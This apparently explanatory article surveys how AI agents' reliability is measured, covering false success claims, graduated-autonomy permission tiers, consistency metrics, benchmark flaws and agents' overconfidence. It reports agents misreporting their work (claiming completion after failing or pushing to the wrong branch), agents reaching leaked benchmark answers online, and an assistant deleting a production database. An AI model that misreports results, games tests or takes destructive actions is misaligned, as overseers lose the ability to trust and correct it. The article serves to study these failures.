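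Pan and colleagues show the effect of clustering in records of disengagements, in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, from tests in California between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After the researchers allowed for this, the decline could have been due to chance. The same data show why a log should also count successful work. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had 58, at a rate of 0.593. For agents, the equivalent of mileage could be hours of work or tool calls. Pan and colleagues report that no field repository yet records agents' failures together with such figures.

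### Who decides that a run succeeded

The easiest way to label a run is to accept the agent's own account of the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing claims with the actual state of the database in simulated customer-service work. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. The airline agents succeeded in 78% of runs, but a log based on their claims would have shown about 88%. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents made false claims in only 3% of failed runs.

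A claim can also be wrong because the agent checked only part of the job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch of the code repository, so the requested change never arrived. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based browser agents reported completing the task in at least 99% of their runs on deliberately altered tasks, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed.

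Asking another language model to read the trace doesn't solve the problem. Advani tried five models as judges with five kinds of prompt, and none separated false successes from real ones in the customer-service runs with an AUROC above 0.65. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, although it was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark.

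*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reruns a benchmark's own grader on the saved output and reports the result beside the original score. Most real work has no automatic grader, so a person has to check a sample. If the developer picks 60 of 1,000 logged successes at random and finds no faults, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5%, or 50 of the 1,000. If she checks only the results that look suspicious, she may find more faults but can't estimate the overall rate.

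The developer's checks also have to be good at catching faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the developer's checks catch only half of all faults, 300 clean runs support an upper bound on the fault rate of about 2%, not 1%.

### Which tasks reach the agent

People usually delegate the tasks they expect an agent to do well. If a developer gives the agent simple bugs and keeps the awkward ones, a 96% success rate describes only its work on simple bugs. A good record makes her more likely to hand over harder work, to which the 96% doesn't apply. She could learn more by giving the agent a random sample of all her tasks and reviewing every result.

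METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a related problem when it measured how much AI tools speed up open-source developers. Some developers didn't take part, and those who did left out some of their tasks. METR concluded that the speedup could be much higher for the missing developers and tasks.

Human review also distorts the record. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that sells a system for controlling agents' actions, note that such a system learns from runs that a person has approved. If the reviewer catches bad actions before they happen, a clean record is partly evidence about the reviewer. A rule that then removes the reviewer relies on the agent's failure rate without review, which nobody has measured.

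### Disasters that an average hides

One coding agent fails in 5% of runs, and each failure wastes ten minutes. Another fails in 1%, but one in ten of its failures destroys a database that takes 40 hours to rebuild, while the rest waste ten minutes each. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a failure by its average severity. By this measure, the first agent wastes an average of 0.5 minutes per run and the second about 2.5, so the agent with the better success rate does about five times as much damage.

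Severity weights can't account for a disaster that hasn't happened. The second agent destroys a database once in a thousand runs, so it probably won't destroy one in a 300-run test. Some designs therefore set a separate minimum for the most serious risks. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten measures into a trust score out of 100, but caps it at 30 if security or either of two other critical measures falls below 30. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids a combined score and recommends setting minimum results before testing.

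### Letting the record set permissions

Under graduated autonomy, an agent gains permissions when it performs well and loses them when it performs badly. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes a system built from the company's own cloud products. The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%.

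| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list data |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write data, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation. To move up, it must keep its score more than five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window. It moves down as soon as its safety score drops below a separate minimum, even if its other scores are high. Software outside the agent enforces the permissions, so the agent can't ignore a demotion.

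The design includes several of the remedies above. It mixes test cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of the agent's traffic, which provides labels that don't depend on the agent's claims. Any change to the prompt, configuration or tools triggers new tests before release, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the new version. When operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70.

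But 50 actions are not much evidence for full access. Even 50 independent actions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 5.8%, and an agent may take 50 closely related actions in a single task. The weighting is also generous. If the other four measures are perfect, an agent with 84% accuracy scores 96, enough for promotion to the top tier, and can stay there until its accuracy falls below 64%. Top-tier agents don't wait for approval, so operators have fewer chances to reject a bad action before it happens. AWS reports no results showing that the scheme reduces failures or makes operators' trust more accurate.

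Taneja and Weber calculate how many clean runs would justify removing human approval, given the failure rate an operator will tolerate. A 10% failure rate requires 29 clean runs, 5% requires 59 and 2% requires 149. Each type of action on each resource has its own record, and a rejection resets the count to zero. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 runs on average to get 59 approvals in a row.

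The resets weaken the guarantee as well as requiring more approvals. The 95% confidence applies to one fixed set of 59 runs, but an agent under this rule can keep trying until it has a lucky streak. Even an agent that fails 10% of the time would eventually pass, after about 5,000 approvals on average. Taneja and Weber acknowledge a related problem with keeping many records at once. If 100 types of action each have a 5% chance of being wrongly exempted from human approval, about five will be. They tested whether their software blocks forbidden actions, but not whether these thresholds lead to fewer failures.

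### Track records for public statements

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) applies the idea to public figures and organisations. Its proposed reliability tracker would collect a person's past statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events and the promises with what the person did. A browser widget would then show a rating for each kind of statement, with a health warning for unreliable sources. Forethought estimates that assessing one person could cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

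Public figures can choose what goes on their record, much as the developer chooses what to delegate. A pundit can improve her rating by predicting only what everyone already expects, or by deleting old mistakes. Forethought suggests tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes things as well. It leaves open how to persuade people to use the ratings and how to avoid lawsuits. An agent is easier to assess in one respect, because a developer can give it the same task 50 times, while nobody can ask a pundit to predict the same election again under the same conditions. Forethought says early prototypes exist but offers no evidence that reliability tracking changes what people believe or how honest public figures are.

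### Less checking on bigger jobs

A good record can create a risk of its own. After 300 clean bug fixes, the developer may trust the agent enough to stop reading its changes and let it work on the payment system, where a mistake would do the most damage. Her log may also start to look better because she is checking less. If ten of every hundred results are faulty and she checks every result, the log shows a 90% success rate. If she checks only a tenth of the results and counts the rest as successes, it shows about 99%.

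Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, so less approval doesn't always mean less attention. That may be a sensible way to supervise the agent, but the finding doesn't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

The developer can easily repair the log by leaving unchecked runs out of the success rate. To decide what to check, she has to consider the stakes separately from the record. Suppose the agent first fails 10% of the time on jobs where a mistake wastes an hour. Leaving a job unchecked then loses six minutes on average, less than a ten-minute check. Later the failure rate falls to 1%, but a mistake on the new job would waste 40 hours. The expected loss is now 24 minutes, so she should check the work even though the agent fails a tenth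 as often.

Even that calculation is too optimistic if the 1% comes from bug fixes and the new job is a migration. Taneja and Weber's design doesn't use the estimate for actions that nobody can undo. It sorts actions into 33 types, and 13 of them, including destructive commands and access to credentials, always need review, however long the clean record.

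## Benchmarks that run the same agent many times

A log of real work rarely contains the same task twice. Once the coding agent has fixed a bug, the developer can't find out whether it would have succeeded on a second attempt. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with known answers, avoid this problem because researchers can reset the tasks and run the agent again. Repeated runs show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random.

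### One success or eight in a row

Two measures with similar names summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all *k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. The table compares this agent with one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth.

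| | Fails at random | Always fails the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Pass@k suits work where a good attempt is easy to identify. If the developer has a thorough test suite, she can let the agent try eight times and keep a version that passes. A customer-service agent usually gets one attempt at each refund, and many customers make the same request, so pass^k is closer to what its supervisor needs to know.

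### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency is how similar repeated runs are, robustness is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change, and predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

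| Dimension | Metric | Calculation (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between two runs' mixes of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by the mean |
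| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Changed formats | Accuracy with new formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Paraphrases | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Both together | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
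| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with one |

Suppose the coding agent reads a file, edits it and then tests it in one run, but reads, tests and then edits in another. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for types of action is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three steps, so the score for order is 0.33. If the standard deviation of its costs is half the mean, its resource score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If rewording the instructions cuts its accuracy from 80% to 68%, its paraphrase score is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85.

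The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcomes, actions and resources each count for a third of the consistency score. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier metric alone. The researchers suggest leaving out the action metrics for creative work, where variety can be useful.

They also leave safety out of the average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high score. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. They calculate safety as

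safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

This score can also obscure rare but severe harm. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes minor harm in 4%, because minor harm has a quarter of the weight.

### How the experiment worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that most people can answer with some effort, but an agent has to browse the web, read files or run code to answer them. The agent's answer must match a short reference answer. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other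 24.

Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. At zero, any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. Agents that need a higher temperature to perform well might be less consistent than these results suggest.

The robustness tests used five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Some paraphrases changed the task slightly. In one sample question, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one paraphrase names Paris, which saves the agent a step. In other runs, the test software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, or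 changed field names and date formats. After each task, the agent reviewed the whole exchange and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models from all three companies followed a similar pattern. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose a similar mix of actions on each run but in a different order.

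Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, covers the same 15 models. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tracker therefore can't show whether later models, starting with Claude Opus 4.8, have closed the gap. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability also depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

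On Princeton University's tracker, agents' accuracy across both benchmarks ranges from 17% to 80%, while their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges exaggerate how much more agents differ in accuracy than in reliability, because even a very weak agent can get a high reliability score. The agent with 17% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other agents, because it usually fails the same tasks every time. The difference also looks smaller if we measure reliability by its distance from a perfect score, which falls from 0.31 for the least reliable agent to 0.13 for the most reliable.

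Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, that a straight-line projection would give agents perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They may be right, but two years of results on two benchmarks can't confirm it.

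Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The models there became better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail. The paper suggests that such predictions are easier on τ-bench because the simulated customer's replies give the agent clues about whether it has succeeded.

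Even on τ-bench, the improvement started from a very low level. Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rises when the least confident answers are set aside. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than discarding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these agents, a supervisor who used the agent's confidence to choose which refunds to check would gain almost nothing over choosing at random.

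### Correcting the consistency score

The preprint contained an error in the formula for outcome consistency, which four readers independently reported. If *p* is the share of successful runs and *s*² is the sample variance of the outcomes, the two versions for a single task are:

preprint: 1 − *s*² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

corrected: 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

The preprint's version also had a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, so *p* is 0.8 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16. The sample variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by the number of runs minus one, or (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 4 = 0.2. The preprint's formula then gives 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.16 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. The corrected formula gives 0.6² = 0.36.

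| Successes in five runs | Preprint's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The preprint's score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. An agent that failed a task once in five runs scored no higher for consistency on that task than one that failed it twice. Rabanser and colleagues reported scores from 30% to 75% in the blog post. The tracker now shows 0.55 to 0.87, but the models and test software have changed too. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which formula produced them, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of agent metrics, still prints the old formula.

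The corrected score accurately describes the five observed runs, as intended, but it tends to be too high for an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0. However, five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes all succeed or all fail by luck, so such an agent would score 0.2 on average. This bias shrinks with more runs, falling to 0.05 with 20.

### Leaked answers and faulty answer keys

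Princeton researchers list three ways agents could get GAIA's answers without solving the tasks. The folder containing each task's input also held a file with the correct answer. File paths included the benchmark's name, which revealed that the agent was taking a known test. Copies of the answers were also available online, and agents often went straight to them. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked the websites. They also found that agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing.

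Such errors can distort reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that looks up the answer may succeed in all five runs, while an agent without the component may fail in all five. Both would get a perfect score for outcome consistency, but neither result is much evidence of how the agent would do similar work outside the test.

Wrong answer keys can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on ten tasks and gets nine right, but the key wrongly marks two of those nine as failures. Its measured success rate is then 70%, so it looks overconfident by 20 percentage points even though it is perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 verified ones, and found that predictability and safety were better on the verified tasks for almost every agent. Calibration improved most, but consistency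 and robustness did not improve reliably. Some of the discarded tasks had ambiguous instructions rather than wrong answers, so part of the improvement may come from clearer tasks.

### Paraphrases and tool faults

Rewording the instructions harmed agents' performance more than tool faults or changed formats did. Averaged over the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker, the robustness scores are 0.86 for paraphrases, 0.95 for changed formats and 0.97 for tool faults. Paraphrases did the most harm on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search. τ-bench allows only a few valid actions, so a small misunderstanding does less harm.

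The fault test may have been too easy, though. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) returned a fault to the agent, and in a task with 20 tool calls the agent had roughly a 35% chance of seeing at least one. A high score would then be due in large part to the software's retries.

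Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found that changing the task's environment hurt agents more than rewording the prompts. They tested two agents, one built on GPT-5-mini and one on Kimi-K2, on benchmarks for fixing software, transforming data and calling functions. Consistency stayed fairly high, at 0.75 to 0.90, when they reworded the prompts. But when they switched the function-calling benchmark's data format from JSON to XML, the Kimi-K2 agent succeeded on only 0.1% of tasks because it kept writing invalid XML. When they moved software bug reports into a simulated issue tracker that the agent had to query, its accuracy fell to about 25%.

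The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Renaming a field or reformatting a date, as Rabanser's team did, is a milder change than requiring an agent to write in a new format. Fetching a bug report from an issue tracker also adds a step, which arguably makes the task harder. A robustness score measures how an agent handles the changes that the researchers chose, so a developer about to move her bug reports to a new system would have to test that change herself.

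### Comparing runs in pairs

Raj and colleagues measure consistency with a U-statistic, an average over all possible pairs of runs:

*U* = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ number of pairs

The runs can include the original prompt and several paraphrases. In the simplest version, two runs have a similarity of 1 if both pass or both fail, and 0 otherwise. Four successes in five runs give six agreeing pairs out of ten, so *U* is 0.6. Two runs by an agent that succeeds half the time would agree 50% of the time by chance. Rescaling *U* so that 0.5 becomes 0 gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, compared with 0.36 from Rabanser's corrected formula. The rescaled score doesn't overstate an erratic agent's consistency, because an agent with a 50% chance of success would score exactly 0 on average.

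Pairs also help to separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation between runs. The researchers compare the sequences of actions in original and altered runs with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

similarity among original runs + similarity among altered runs − 2 × similarity between original and altered runs

If all three averages are 0.7, the result is 0, because the altered runs differ from the original runs no more than the original runs differ from one another. If the average similarity between the two groups drops to 0.5, the result is 0.4, and the change has probably altered how the agent works.

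The paper also includes a significance test for whether an agent is perfectly consistent. The test adds little, because two runs with different outcomes already prove that the agent isn't. The size of the score is more informative than its statistical significance.

### How much depends on the software around the model

A benchmark score measures a whole agent, which includes a scaffold as well as a model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and turns its output into actions. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, and acknowledge that others could produce very different results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test on τ-bench's retail tasks, in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 percentage points, or four tasks out of 15. Each combination of model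 and scaffold ran only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

Variance-component analysis estimates how much such choices matter across a whole set of results. It splits the differences in scores into parts due to the model, the task, the scaffold and combinations of them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, including GAIA and τ-bench. If *V* is the variance from each source, the reliability of a ranking of models is

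*V*(model) ÷ [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task) ÷ tasks + *V*(model × scaffold) ÷ scaffolds + *V*(other) ÷ (tasks × scaffolds)]

A result of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and scaffolds, and 0 means the ranking is all noise. *V*(model × scaffold) is large when some models do especially well in particular scaffolds. Suppose it equals *V*(model) and researchers use two scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks. The two terms divided by the number of tasks then disappear, leaving 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. With two scaffolds, adding tasks can't raise the result above 0.67, but using eight scaffolds would raise it to 0.89.

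In the real data, rankings of complete agents were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. Reliability for rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it by no more than 0.097. For a ranking across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. A developer can therefore place some trust in a ranking of complete agents if she uses the same scaffold and her work resembles the benchmark. The ranking may be a poor guide if she plans to put the top-ranked model into her own scaffold.

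This analysis can't measure how consistent an agent is, because Hardy and colleagues rarely had more than one run of the same agent on the same task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,240 agent runs, including repeats of the same setup, on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. The instructions, time limit, model size and other settings varied between setups. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of exactly the same setup.

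The 54% share due to repetition depends on which settings the researchers varied. All three models came from the Qwen3.5 family, and a wider range of models would probably have made that share smaller. Still, running each setup only once could easily have ranked the wrong one first. The information given to the agent had a larger effect than either model size or the time limit, and it also improved calibration. Telling agents to verify their answers barely changed how they checked their work, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially.

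### Who judges the harm

The safety scores come from another language model, GPT-4o, which read each trace, looked for violations such as wrong refunds or skipped identity checks, and rated their severity from 0 to 10. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. On PREreview, a site for reviews of new research, an outside reviewer of the preprint points out that nobody knows how reliably GPT-4o judges harm. The reviewer also warns that if some of the twelve metrics rise and fall together, the overall score counts the same property twice.

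Converting ratings into scores also makes some violations look milder. The instructions given to GPT-4o classify exposed personal data as "high" severity, rated 6 to 8. But Rabanser and colleagues count ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, which has half the weight of high. A company that handles medical records would probably want to weight such violations differently.

Safety rankings may not carry over to other tests either. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a variance-component analysis of models on four safety benchmarks, each with four scaffolds. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the ranking's reliability was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anything from mostly noise to fairly dependable. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and relatively badly on others.

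Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of real failures, including the Replit assistant's deletion of a production database. They didn't test that assistant, and their 26 airline tasks, run five times each, are too few to reveal rare disasters.

### Whether better models make these metrics unnecessary

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so developers who concentrate on accuracy may not get reliability as well. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would follow from 100% accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and is perfectly calibrated if it always claims 100% confidence. But they say that agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks.

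The objection is partly right well before accuracy reaches 100%, because the metrics are less independent of accuracy than the authors claim. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy this minimum is only 0.36, so consistency still provides a lot of information beyond accuracy, but at 99% the minimum is 0.96. The Brier metric also rises with accuracy, since an agent that is right 99% of the time can score 0.99 by always claiming complete confidence.

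Other parts of reliability don't automatically improve with accuracy. If an agent reports the same confidence on every task, that confidence can't help anyone find the 1% that fail. The agent's accuracy might drop to 80% when a user rewords the request, and each of its rare failures might delete a database. These problems would matter less if failures became rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues put the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999%, and doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

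| Success rate per task | Chance of 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% |

The developer can accept a much less reliable agent if she reads every change before merging it, because most failures then only waste the time she spends rejecting them. When an agent issues refunds without review, its mistakes reach customers directly.

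## Tests of whether agents know when they will fail

An agent that issues refunds without review would do less harm if it could tell which refunds it was likely to get wrong and pass those to a person. Researchers test this ability by asking agents how likely they are to succeed, then comparing the answers with the results. Most agents are heavily overconfident, but an operator can correct much of the overconfidence using a record of past outcomes. It is harder to get estimates that separate good work from bad. Agents' estimates have been little better than guesses on software tasks, and the same was true of most agents in the Princeton tests on airline refunds. Agents that search the web for an answer do better, and by the end can usually tell fairly well whether they found it.

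### Overconfidence before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software jobs that typically require changes to about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each model, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished set of code changes, called a patch. In one variant, the researchers told it to search the patch for bugs before estimating. The estimating agents could read files but not run code, so that they couldn't see the test results.

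| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average confidence after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average confidence after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

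All three models overestimated their success rate by at least a factor of two. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. A developer who accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would have accepted 72% of the faulty patches.

A different company's model isn't necessarily a more sceptical reviewer. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex was more confident in its own patches (74% on average) than in Gemini's (51%), but Gemini was more confident in GPT's patches (91%) than in its own (72%). Agreement between models wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. Before starting work, all three models tested made the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

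All three companies have since released newer models, and I know of no repeat of this experiment with them.

The closest evidence from a more recent model comes from *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which tested GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and two small models on command-line tasks. Each model estimated its chances of success from the task description alone and made 32 attempts at each task.

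| | Success rate on the two benchmarks | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% and 62% | 13 and 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% and 32% | 22 and 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% and 22% | 38 and 41 |

GLM-5.2 was much less overconfident than the models in the software study, partly because its tasks were easier. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. The small models, the kind people run on their own devices, gave far less accurate estimates on the same tasks.

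### Weak separation of good patches from bad

GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews had an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Kaddour and colleagues had only 22 to 35 successes per model, so the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the reviewer may have been guessing or moderately useful.

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better when they estimated the chance of success before the work than when they reviewed the finished patch, although the reviewer had more information. None of the differences is statistically significant, and all three would point the same way a quarter of the time by chance. But the researchers offer a plausible explanation: a tidy patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimate before the work was 45%,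 because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed.

The reviewers couldn't run code, so they may have done worse than they would in practice. An agent working for a developer can usually run the existing tests, although passing those tests doesn't guarantee that a patch does what the developer asked.

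### Doubts in the middle of a task

A warning halfway through a run would be more useful than one at the end, because the developer could stop the agent before it wasted time or did damage. In the software study, the models estimated the chance of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, well below its actual success rate, and it dropped slightly further in the runs that succeeded. A rule that stopped any run with falling confidence would have stopped nearly all of Claude's runs. Gemini's estimates were the exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two.

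Falling confidence can make an agent look better calibrated without making its warnings more useful. GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints because its average estimate moved closer to 35%. Its AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separate successes from failures, was 0.53 at both checkpoints.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of early warning in newer models. They gave five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, hard research questions that required searching the web, and asked for a confidence figure at every step. Halfway through a run, the average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 for stated confidence or for any of four measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. It was still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete, and combining the measures didn't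 help.

Agents often change direction, which helps to explain this. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% once a new combination of search terms led to the right man. The low figures applied to searches the agent was about to abandon. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last change, but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

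By the final step, stated confidence distinguished successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The difference from the software study may come from the tasks as well as the models. An agent looking for a fact can check its answer against the clues in the question, and it can often detect when it has found nothing. A reviewer reading a patch has no comparable way to check whether the code works.

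Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes and then rerunning the task if its confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway through. Rerunning suits research questions, where a failed run wastes only time and computing power, but it doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending a wrong refund.

### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

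The standard reviewers in the software study noted what was right with a patch and rarely tried to break it, much as people who want to confirm that something works tend to look for evidence that it does. In one task, an agent had to make a book identifier appear in search results, and its patch failed. The standard reviewer had seen a plausible one-line change and given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to find bugs gave it 25%, after discovering that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

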